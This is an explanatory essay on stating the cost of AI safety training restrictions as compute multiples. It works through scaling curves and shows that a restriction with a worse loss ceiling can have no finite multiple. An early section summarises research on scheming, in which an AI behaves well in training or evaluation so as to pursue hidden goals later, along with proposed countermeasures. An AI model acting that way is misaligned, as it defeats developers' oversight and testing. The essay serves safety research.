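# Alignment penalties that extra training compute cannot recover

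## Stating the cost of a training restriction in compute

A training restriction is a limit that an AI developer places on how a model learns, for safety. It may apply to the training data, what earns reward, how far the model drifts from its starting point, or the form of its reasoning. Such limits usually have some drawback, which researchers often state as a compute multiple, the ratio of the compute that two training recipes need to reach the same performance. If the restricted recipe needs 1.5 times as much compute as the unrestricted one, a developer can decide whether the restriction is worth the extra 50%. This measure relies on the assumption that more compute can recover whatever was lost because of the restriction, which is sometimes false.

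### Scheming and the restrictions proposed against it

Many of the proposed restrictions target scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, used a narrower definition: a schemer understands the process that trains it, and performs well in it specifically to gain power later for itself or for other AIs. He put the chance that standard methods would produce this, in a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme, at about 25 percent. More recent definitions leave power out. According to *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a scheming AI behaves as its developers intend while it believes that it is in training or under evaluation, and pursues its own goals when it believes that it is not. The shortest version, "covertly pursuing misaligned goals", comes from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing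 Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI. On any of these definitions a competent schemer passes the tests meant to catch it, so researchers have also looked for ways to make training less likely to produce one. The main proposals are these:

- Reward the model only over short horizons. Scheming requires goals that reach beyond the training task, and Carlsmith suggests shorter tasks as a fairly simple way to lower the risk.
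- Replace rewards for outcomes with imitation or with approval of each step. Under imitation the model learns to reproduce what a person would do; Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assesses several such schemes. Under the approval method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, devised against multi-step reward hacking (winning reward through a series of moves the designer would not want), an overseer rates how useful each step looks for the future, and the step's later consequences never feed back into its reward.
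- Limit drift from the starting model. The usual tool is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the new model and the old one give every output the same probability.
- Remove text about AI testing and oversight from the training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a 2023 post, argues that a model will struggle to evade countermeasures it has never read about.
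- Keep the model's reasoning in readable text. Carlsmith expects that this would make a schemer's extra planning more costly to it, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* urges developers to preserve the transparency they now have.

Developers do not accept all of these restrictions as necessary. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models by reinforcement learning, drops the KL penalty, arguing that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a weak starting model limits how good the trained model can become.

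The safety benefit is also uncertain in places. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar experiment on a model resembling o4-mini, in which the effects of documents about misbehaving AI tended to disappear after training for reasoning. Both experiments added text, so they are only indirect evidence about removing it. A compute multiple doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it gives the extra compute a restriction requires whether or not the restriction improves safety.

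### Compute, loss and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a common estimate, used for example in *LeRoPE* (2026), is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it trains on. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

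The usual measure of how well a language model has learned is its loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Loss falls with compute in a fairly regular way. Researchers train models at several sizes, take the best loss at each level of compute and fit a scaling curve through the points. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) uses a typical form:

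L(C) = E + (C_c / C)^β

Here C_c sets the scale and β sets how fast the second term shrinks. As C grows, that term approaches zero and the loss approaches E, which is the recipe's ceiling, the limit on its performance. (On a graph of loss, the ceiling is the lowest line, since lower loss means higher performance.) Researchers estimate E by fitting the curve over the range of compute they used, so it is an extrapolation and not a loss that anyone has observed a model reach.

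As an invented example, let E be 2.0 and β be 0.15, with compute measured in units of C_c. The loss is then 3.0 at 1 unit, about 2.5 at 100 units and about 2.25 at 10,000 units. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above E. The first increase lowers the loss by about 0.5, while the second lowers it by about 0.25 and takes a hundred times as much additional compute.

### The alignment tax

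The cost of a training restriction is part of the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, includes developer time, extra compute and reduced performance in the term and describes two extremes. With "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy anything else. With "Max Tax", alignment eliminates all performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and no useful system. The entry places the likely outcome somewhere in between.

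Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made an early attempt to quantify these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He separates the effort of aligning a model (a development tax) and the delay before release (a time-to-deployment tax) from a performance tax, which exists when the aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned one. Leike measures the performance tax as the percentage of extra compute the aligned model needs when answering questions to match the unaligned model's score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100 percent. The tax can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores.

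Leike's conversion uses inference compute, which a developer spends each time the model runs. Researchers now mostly quote multiples for training restrictions in training compute, which the developer spends once. Both conversions assume that some amount of extra compute gets the aligned model back to Z.

### The compute-equivalent gain, forwards and in reverse

The training-compute version grew out of work on improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to think step by step. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as follows:

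1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance p without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C when the technique is in use.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.

The gain is C′/C. The first two steps are measurements, but the third requires a curve because usually nobody has trained a model that matches p* exactly.

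An estimate by Davidson and colleagues illustrates the third step. In mathematics, a second model called a verifier can pick the best of many candidate solutions. Training the verifier on people's checks of every reasoning step, instead of on the final answer alone, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. A larger model with roughly 200 times the training compute and the old kind of verifier had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

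That answer depends on how much the larger model gained. If 200 times the compute had added 40 points, the same 8-point improvement would have converted to a factor of about 3. Davidson and colleagues note that the relation between compute and capability differs between model families, and that their measure is therefore relative to a family. The measure also depends on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, so any single multiplier is the gain at one chosen level of compute.

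To express a restriction's effect in compute, researchers run the procedure in reverse. They train one model with the restriction and one without, using the same compute, and the restricted model normally performs worse. The unrestricted curve gives the best performance at each level of compute without the restriction, and the restricted curve gives the best performance with it. Suppose the invented curve above is the unrestricted one. At 10,000 units of compute, it gives a loss of 2.25, while the restricted model has a loss of 2.5. The unrestricted curve reaches 2.5 at 100 units, a hundredth of the compute, so the compute slowdown is 100.

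A developer who wants to recover the lost performance needs a different figure, the extra-compute multiple, which is how much more compute the restricted recipe needs to get down to 2.25. Finding it requires the restricted recipe's curve, and if that curve levels off above 2.25, no such multiple exists.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, report the reciprocal of the slowdown, which they call the compute ratio. Their concern is dangerous knowledge, such as virology, that a developer might want to keep out of some models. They fit a curve to an ordinary model's loss during training and find the fraction of training it had completed when its loss equaled the restricted model's final loss. In a small test on synthetic children's stories, they left certain topics out of the training data. The ratio was 0.65 on one of the missing topics, stories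 about deadlines, and 0.96 on the main body of stories. These ratios correspond to slowdowns of about 1.5 and 1.04.

The developer wants a large slowdown in the forget domain, the subject matter the restriction is supposed to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a 7,000-fold slowdown there. A slowdown in the retain domain, which is everything the restriction is supposed to leave intact, is an unwanted side effect.

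Developers have good reasons to want a single compute figure. Scores on different tests are not in comparable units. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a 10 percent accuracy gain on a mathematics benchmark and the same gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and they offer compute as a "common currency" between them. Differences in loss are also hard to compare because, as Roland and colleagues observe, each further reduction takes more compute than the one before. Compute also has a price, so developers can put a multiple directly into a budget. The multiple they can tolerate varies enormously with the use. Leike thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He could accept far more for AI systems that do alignment research: if that work costs 1 percent as much as developing the next system, a tax of 1,000 percent raises it to only 11 percent.

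### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

Hubinger, who wrote his overview at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already divided competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system in the proposed way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the system, if training succeeds, can do the work that people want advanced AI to do.

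Hubinger's discussion of imitative amplification shows how a method can be competitive to train and still fall short on performance. In this scheme a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, and then the process repeats with the improved model. Hubinger thought imitation of human language would probably be competitive to train for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. With ideal training, the model approaches what an enormous tree of people, each consulting others, could work out together. If hard problems take flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce, the system will fail at them, however little compute its training takes.

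A compute multiple belongs on the training side of this division. It measures how much more training compute a restricted model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it can reflect a worse product only by converting the shortfall into compute. This conversion is harmless when the restricted model is only a bit behind and its performance curve has the same ceiling, because the model can then catch up with the stated amount of compute.

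But the multiple also misses whatever its underlying performance measure misses. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because most techniques help only in a narrow domain while compute tends to help everywhere. Similarly, a rare skill could disappear completely even when the multiple on average loss is only 1.1, because rare skills contribute very little to the average.

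Farquhar and colleagues describe a loss of this sort in their own method. An agent that learns only from an overseer's approval will not pick up strategies that the overseer cannot understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. They compare the excellent ones to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Training the agent for longer under the same overseer does not increase its incentive to find such a move.

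## How the multiple is calculated and where it has no answer

Let U(C) be the loss that the unrestricted recipe reaches with training compute C, and let R(C) be the loss that the restricted recipe reaches with the same compute. Both losses fall as compute grows, so each function has an inverse. U⁻¹(p) is the compute the unrestricted recipe needs to reach a loss of p, and R⁻¹(p) is the compute the restricted recipe needs. The compute multiple at p is

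m(p) = R⁻¹(p) / U⁻¹(p)

There is a separate ratio for every p, and nothing forces the ratios to agree.

### The two directions

The extra-compute multiple and the compute slowdown are both values of m, taken at different losses:

extra-compute multiple = m(U(C)) = R⁻¹(U(C)) / C

compute slowdown = m(R(C)) = C / U⁻¹(R(C))

The extra-compute multiple is measured at the unrestricted model's loss, and the slowdown at the restricted model's loss. Suppose the slowdown at 10^24 FLOP is 10. An unrestricted run of 10^23 FLOP then matches a restricted run of 10^24 FLOP, so the extra-compute multiple at 10^23 FLOP is also 10. At the same C, the two figures differ only because m changes between the two losses.

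Published work uses both directions, sometimes under the same name. Davidson and colleagues measure their compute-equivalent gain at the better model's performance. This corresponds to the extra-compute multiple if a restriction is treated as a technique the developer has to do without. They call the opposite direction "equally valid" but warn that the two give different values when the gain varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses the opposite direction, defining its gain f(C) as the number for which the better algorithm, using compute C/f(C), matches the weaker one using C. The 7,000-fold figure in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* is also a slowdown, which the researchers found by interpolating along the curve of their unfiltered models.

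The slowdown is popular partly because it is easy to measure. The unrestricted recipe passed through the restricted model's loss on its way to a lower one, so researchers can usually calculate the slowdown from runs they have already done. Finding the extra-compute multiple usually requires going beyond those runs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a comparison of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, ran into this difficulty. It takes a reference level of performance and finds the smallest compute at which a candidate reaches it. Two candidates, the NeoX model design and a text collection called the Pile, did worse than the older ones they were compared with, so the researchers had to extrapolate to get their multipliers. This extrapolation assumes that the weaker recipe eventually reaches the target.

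To see when that assumption holds, give both curves the usual form, with separate constants:

U(C) = E + (a/C)^α

R(C) = E′ + (b/C)^β

Here E and E′ are the two ceilings, α and β set how quickly each recipe approaches its ceiling, and a and b set the scale. Solving each equation for compute gives

U⁻¹(p) = a (p − E)^(−1/α), for p above E

R⁻¹(p) = b (p − E′)^(−1/β), for p above E′

### Parallel curves

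If the ceilings and the exponents are both equal, the powers of (p − E) cancel and m(p) = b/a at every loss. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis, the restricted curve is the unrestricted curve moved a fixed distance to the right. The extra-compute multiple equals the slowdown, and neither depends on C. A restriction that needs 50 percent more compute in a small experiment therefore needs the same percentage more in the largest run.

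Much ordinary reasoning about compute relies on this picture of parallel curves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses a drawing of two parallel lines to explain "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by an efficiency gain, though it says the drawing is oversimplified. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an influential attempt to measure how fast training recipes improve, also assumes parallel curves. Its model gives every year's recipe the same irreducible loss E, and represents progress as factors that multiply the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Between any two years, those factors combine into one constant multiple. The model therefore cannot represent a recipe with a worse ceiling, whatever the data look like.

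### The same ceiling, approached more slowly

Now let the ceilings be equal but let the restricted recipe have the smaller exponent, so that β is less than α. Then

m(p) = (b/a) (p − E)^−(1/β − 1/α)

As p approaches E, this grows without limit. Substituting R(C) and U(C) for p gives the two directions:

compute slowdown = (b^(β/α) / a) × C^(1 − β/α)

extra-compute multiple = (b / a^(α/β)) × C^(α/β − 1)

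The slowdown and the extra-compute multiple are both finite at every C and form straight lines on a log-log graph, but the extra-compute multiple rises faster. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.10, the slowdown grows as the cube root of compute and the extra-compute multiple as the square root. A millionfold increase in compute raises the slowdown 100-fold and the extra-compute multiple 1,000-fold. The slowdown's exponent cannot exceed 1, while the extra-compute multiple's exponent has no upper limit.

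An appendix to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses published constants to compare two rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The "Kaplan" rule of 2020 favours larger models, and the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 scales the two about equally. The appendix assumes that the Chinchilla scaling law is true and calculates what a developer loses by following the Kaplan rule. Both rules lead to the same ceiling, but the loss above it shrinks with an exponent of about 0.154 under the Chinchilla rule and eventually 0.0756 under the Kaplan rule. The slowdown formula therefore gives growth of C^(1 − 0.0756/0.154), or about C^0.51, which agrees with the appendix's result of C^0.508 for very large runs. The extra-compute multiple grows faster, with an exponent of about 1.03. For the same pair of curves, ten times the compute eventually makes the slowdown about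 three times larger and the extra-compute multiple more than ten times larger.

Curves with different exponents also cross somewhere, and the restricted recipe performs better below the crossing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay on how algorithms improve, cites a study in which filtering the training data for quality helped at small compute and hurt at large compute. A safety restriction with this pattern would seem to have no penalty, or even to help, in a small-compute experiment.

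### A worse ceiling

Suppose instead that the restricted recipe's ceiling is worse by an amount δ, so that E′ = E + δ. The formula for R⁻¹(p) now has an answer only for losses above E + δ. The unrestricted recipe passes that level at the crossover compute,

C_x = a δ^(−1/α)

and beyond C_x no extra-compute multiple exists.

The approach to C_x is easiest to follow when the two recipes differ in nothing but their ceilings (b = a and β = α). Write x for the unrestricted model's loss above its own ceiling, (a/C)^α. Then

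extra-compute multiple = (x / (x − δ))^(1/α)

compute slowdown = ((x + δ) / x)^(1/α)

As compute rises towards C_x, x falls towards δ, so the denominator of the first expression goes to zero and the multiple goes to infinity. Once x is smaller than δ, the restricted recipe would have to perform better than its own ceiling to match the unrestricted model, which is impossible.

The slowdown, by contrast, is always defined, because the restricted model's loss is always above E and so some amount of compute gives the unrestricted recipe the same loss. As C grows, that amount approaches the crossover compute, C_x, so the slowdown approaches C/C_x. However much compute a developer uses, the restricted model is no better than an unrestricted model trained with C_x.

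On logarithmic axes, the slope of the slowdown is δ/(x + δ), which rises from near 0 towards 1 as compute grows. At a slope of 1, ten times the compute makes the slowdown ten times as large, because almost all of the added compute is wasted. At the crossover, where x equals δ, the extra-compute multiple becomes infinite, but the slowdown is still finite, with a value of 2^(1/α) and a slope of one half.

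A restriction can change the ceiling if it alters the training text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes irreducible loss as the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and says it should differ between datasets but not between models. This gives researchers a reason to assume a common ceiling when they compare model designs, but only if every recipe learns from the same text. Suppose a restricted recipe trains on altered text, and extra compute brings the model ever closer to predicting that text perfectly. Its loss on ordinary text then approaches the entropy of ordinary text plus the KL divergence of ordinary text from the altered version. In this limiting case, δ equals that divergence, which no amount of compute removes.

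Distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, can also produce a ceiling. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities while using 3 percent of the compute that went into the teacher. But distillation does not take a developer beyond the capabilities of the best teacher available. The multiple can be far less than 1 below the teacher's level, if the compute used to train the teacher is left out, but there may be no multiple above it.

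### A hypothetical example with a gap of 0.10

For numbers of a realistic size, take the unrestricted curve from the Chinchilla constants in the same appendix, with compute in FLOP:

U(C) = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10^19 / C)^(1/6.5)

Let the restricted curve be R(C) = U(C) + 0.10, where 0.10 is an invented value. At every level of compute, the restricted model then gives the correct next token about 10 percent less probability, on a geometric average, than the unrestricted model.

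At 10^24 FLOP, the unrestricted model's loss is about 0.2205 above its ceiling. To match it, the restricted recipe has to come within 0.1205 of its own ceiling. The ratio of these two numbers is 1.83, and raising it to the power 6.5 gives an extra-compute multiple of 51. For the slowdown, the ratio of 0.3205 to 0.2205 is 1.45, and raising it to the same power gives 11.

| Compute (FLOP) | Unrestricted loss | Restricted loss | Extra-compute multiple | Compute slowdown |
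|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.138 | 2.238 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 2.004 | 2.104 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 10^24 | 1.911 | 2.011 | 51 | 11 |
| 10^25 | 1.845 | 1.945 | 860 | 26 |
| 10^26 | 1.799 | 1.899 | 15 million | 70 |
| 10^27 | 1.766 | 1.866 | none | 230 |

The crossover compute is 5.4 × 10^19 × 0.10^(−6.5), or about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The slowdown there is about 91.

The difference in loss is 0.10 in every row, so a developer who tracked only the losses would see a small, constant penalty. A developer who tracked the slowdown would see it grow steadily, with no sign of trouble between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The extra-compute multiple does eventually show the problem, but small runs give little warning of it. The multiple rises by a factor of 2.3 between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and extending that trend to 10^26 would predict a multiple of about 150, while the true figure is 15 million.

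The crossover is also very sensitive to the size of the gap, which enters with a power of −6.5. Doubling the gap to 0.20 lowers the crossover to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, while halving it to 0.05 raises the crossover to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. With a gap of 0.01, the crossover is at 5.4 × 10^32 FLOP, which is too high to matter much in practice.

Gaps of this size are close to the limit of what curve fitting can resolve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* collects several published estimates of irreducible loss, and two of them, 1.69 and 1.8, come from the same experimental data. Estimates of a single recipe's ceiling can therefore differ by about as much as the gap in the example. Fitting both curves the same way would cancel some of that error, but even a small remaining error matters because each halving of the gap changes the crossover compute by a factor of 90.

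### Unbounded and undefined multiples

In the example, the extra-compute multiple still exists at 10^26 FLOP, but it is about 15 million, so the restricted recipe would need about 1.5 × 10^33 FLOP to catch up. AI 2040, a policy proposal that Forethought discusses, takes 10^26 FLOP as the scale of today's training runs and would let them grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035, which is still too small by a factor of 15. A developer setting this year's budget could no more catch up by adding compute than if the multiple did not exist.

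These cases still need different remedies. When both recipes have the same ceiling but the restricted one approaches it more slowly, the multiple has a value at every level of compute but no upper bound across levels. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of the extra compute, and a more efficient restricted recipe lowers the multiple itself.

Beyond the crossover, C_x, the multiple is undefined. Making the restricted recipe more efficient does not move the crossover, because the formula for C_x does not contain b, the constant for that recipe's efficiency. If researchers made the restricted recipe a thousand times more efficient without changing its ceiling, the multiple at 10^26 FLOP would fall from 15 million to 15,000, but it would still be undefined beyond 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Because the formula contains a, the constant for the unrestricted recipe, making both recipes ten times more efficient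 would lower the crossover to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. General progress in training methods therefore makes the ceiling matter at lower levels of compute. Only a change that reduces δ raises the crossover.

Whether the multiple is defined depends on the level of performance required. In the example, the restricted recipe has a defined multiple for every loss above 1.79. A developer whose product needs a loss of 1.9 could reach it with the restricted recipe by using about 67 times as much compute as the unrestricted one would need.

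### Where published work meets the problem

Undefined multiples also arise in research on algorithmic progress, which estimates how much compute an old recipe would need to match a new one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied progress on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program classifies photographs. One way to measure progress is to fix a level of accuracy and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. They object that the result depends on the level chosen, because early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best current ones.

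They estimate that the compute needed to reach 60 percent accuracy halves every 7.72 months. The halving time falls slowly to 6.71 months at 80 percent and 5.35 at 84 percent, then drops to 0.67 months at 88 percent. Compute requirements therefore fall about threefold per year at 60 percent and about 250,000-fold at 88 percent. The 250,000-fold figure probably reflects a target close to a level that older recipes approach very slowly or never reach, since it is too large to be a believable rate of invention.

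Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model has a ceiling of this kind. It treats accuracy as the product of two terms between 0 and 1, one depending on compute and the other on the number of training images. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the data term, however much compute a developer adds. With their fitted constants, that term is about 0.86 for a 2012 recipe trained on the usual 1.28 million images, so in the model such a recipe never reaches 88 percent. The constants are uncertain enough that the cap could lie between about 77 and 91 percent, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against trusting the model far outside the range of their data.

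*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites them in a short note on edge cases. According to the note, the gain may be undefined at some thresholds if an algorithm "plateaus in performance", which can be described informally as needing "infinite" compute. The paper's main argument concerns recipes that have the same ceiling but different exponents, so it does not rely on the note.

This problem distorted some of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues. They expressed the benefit of training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text, and having it vote among many of its own answers, as a multiple of training compute. This gain was 6 on GSM8k, an easier mathematics benchmark, and 1,200,000 on the harder MATH benchmark. They found some of these estimates implausibly high and attributed this to the straight line they had fitted between scores and the logarithm of compute. They also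 caution that a very high gain may mean only that more training compute does little for the baseline. For programs that let a language model run code or browse the web, they often give no figure, because a language model on its own cannot do those tasks at any scale. A restriction that removed such an ability would also have no multiple on those tasks.

### Scores at chance level

The slowdown can also fail at the low end of the performance scale. Calculating it requires inverting U, but on many tests the unrestricted curve is flat at the bottom, where models do no better than guessing.

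*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports such a curve for each board size from 3 to 9, showing the best play that trained agents achieved at each level of compute. Up to a "takeoff" level of compute, the agents play no better than random. Their strength then climbs by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until it levels off at perfect play. Each step up in board size quadruples the takeoff compute.

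Suppose a restricted agent still plays at random after a training run of compute C. An unrestricted agent plays equally badly with any amount of compute from zero up to the takeoff point. The slowdown could therefore be anything from C divided by the takeoff compute up to infinity, and always choosing the smallest matching compute would give infinity. On a board one size larger, the lowest possible slowdown falls to a quarter even though the restricted agent plays no better, so the slowdown mostly reflects how difficult the game is.

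The extra-compute multiple also fails when the unrestricted model is too small to beat chance. The restricted model can then match it with very little compute, so the restriction appears to have no penalty. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* avoided both problems by converting loss, rather than exam results, into compute. Its filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and its smaller unfiltered models were too weak for the exams to give any signal.

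The calculation also fails when the fitted line slopes downwards. On Aqua, a mathematical test, Davidson and colleagues had results for models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger model scored lower. When they used the line fitted to these results to convert the benefit of step-by-step prompting for the smaller model into a multiple of training compute, they got a gain of 0.05. That would make a helpful technique equivalent to cutting training compute by 95 percent, and they called the figure meaningless when they reported it.

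## How the choice of reference curve changes the figure

A badly fitted reference curve can make a compute multiple meaningless, but even two well-fitted curves can give very different multiples for the same model. Research on algorithmic progress shows how large these differences can be. It uses the same calculation, except that the weaker recipe is an old one rather than a restricted one.

### LSTMs compared with Transformers

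*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares two language model designs. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. The researchers trained both designs on the same web text, with LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from each result and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOP. The loss above 1.9 falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

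Both recipes therefore have the same ceiling but approach it at different rates, so the multiple depends on the loss at which it is measured. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. The multiple rises to 29 at a loss of 4.4 and, by the researchers' extrapolation, to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Starting from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, the fitted exponents predict a multiple of 28.5 at 4.4, close to the reported 29.

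The choice of reference also changes the apparent rate of progress. Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and increases the compute every year without changing the recipe. The efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. The 63 percent growth comes entirely from rising compute, which moves the comparison to lower losses, where LSTMs need increasingly more compute than the Transformers to keep up.

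A restriction that lowers the exponent would behave like the LSTM, and its penalty would grow with the compute budget. But a developer who compared the restricted recipe with another that had the same low exponent would report a small, stable penalty, even as both recipes fell further behind the unrestricted one.

### Extrapolation, tuning and combined effects

The researchers also extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the innovations they counted. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a 22,000-fold gain since 2012. The researchers' own runs stop near 10^17 FLOP, so the 3,360-fold estimate depends heavily on the slopes of the fitted lines.

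To test how heavily the total gain depends on the gap between the two exponents, the researchers made the gap 25 percent larger or smaller. Changing a line's slope requires choosing a point to hold fixed, and that choice greatly affects the result. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the power law's coefficient fixed, which is the same as fixing the line at 1 FLOP, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The wider range exaggerates the uncertainty, because fixing the line at 1 FLOP also changes the predicted losses at levels of compute where the researchers have measurements. Even the narrower range spans a factor of 74. Statistical error in the exponents is tiny by comparison, at most 0.001, but the researchers expect larger errors from the choice of data, the assumed irreducible loss and the tuning of the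 models.

Tuning is a particular problem for new restrictions. The researchers found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and concede that better settings might narrow the gap. They cite SGD (stochastic gradient descent), a simple training algorithm that experts long considered inherently worse for Transformers, until a study nearly closed the gap with the right settings. A new restricted recipe has the same disadvantage, because developers have spent years tuning the unrestricted one. Part of an early multiple may therefore disappear as they learn to train under the restriction.

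The choice of target loss can also hide a ceiling. When the researchers tested innovations one at a time, they compared all the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant had reached. A safety researcher who chose the target this way would find a finite multiple for every restriction, even one with a much worse ceiling, because the target would be a loss that even the weakest model had reached.

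Multiples for separate changes don't always multiply. The researchers took a modern Transformer and reversed four improvements made since 2017, such as a newer way of encoding token order. Multiplying the gains measured one at a time gave 3.55, but reversing all four together gave only 1.33. With the switch from LSTMs included, the product was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. The researchers suspect that taking one part out of a recipe designed around it does more harm than replacing the whole set. These results also depend on the curve. When the researchers used individual training runs instead of the fitted lines, the 1.33 became 2.7 and the 7.9 became 5.9.

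A developer who adopts several restrictions might therefore overestimate their joint penalty by multiplying the separate figures. Multiplying could also underestimate it, since two restrictions could each remove the model's way of coping with the other. Only a comparison between the full set of restrictions and none of them would show the joint penalty.

### Four possible references

To isolate the effect of a restriction, a developer needs the curve for the same recipe with only the restriction removed. Finding the restricted model's loss on that curve gives the compute slowdown, though the slowdown has no definite value on tests where the restricted model scores at chance. Producing the curve requires training unrestricted models, and a developer who thinks the restriction is necessary for safety may be unwilling to do that at large scale. The developer would then have to extrapolate from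 small runs.

A developer can use the restricted recipe's own curve to budget the compute needed to reach a given target. If the target is the unrestricted model's loss, the result is the extra-compute multiple. The target could also come from a customer's requirements or a rival's product. The curve gives no compute figure for targets beyond the restricted recipe's ceiling.

Using the best public recipe as the reference curve shows how much compute an outsider would need to match the restricted model without the restriction. This matters if the restriction is meant to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, since it achieves little when outsiders can train a model that has the ability with little compute. The figure depends strongly on the year of the recipe. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that, at a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better public data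 improved compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better public model designs improved it 3.7-fold.

A private recipe may also be far ahead of the public one. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model that anyone can download, with about 50 times less compute. If Magic adopted a restriction with a slowdown of 5, its recipe would still need only a tenth of DeepSeek's compute. A comparison with the public reference would show no penalty, even though the restriction had wasted four-fifths of Magic's compute.

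The public reference gives no figure if the restricted model is better than the public recipe's ceiling, and the figure is unreliable if nobody has published a curve at the relevant scale. The comparison also requires a common test that is fair to both models. Patel and Han had to use benchmark scores instead of loss because their recipes used different training text.

A rival's frontier, the best models a competitor has trained, shows how far behind the developer would be in the market, but it combines the effect of the restriction with every other difference between the two companies. It usually gives no compute figure, because companies rarely publish the data needed to calculate one. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the loss a model reaches before any reinforcement learning, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's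 record in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Both records plot loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's record plotted against training compute. As published, the records could show when a rival reached the restricted model's loss, but not how much compute the rival used. Even the date is uncertain, because losses from different companies are hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that losses depend on each company's data, training methods and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

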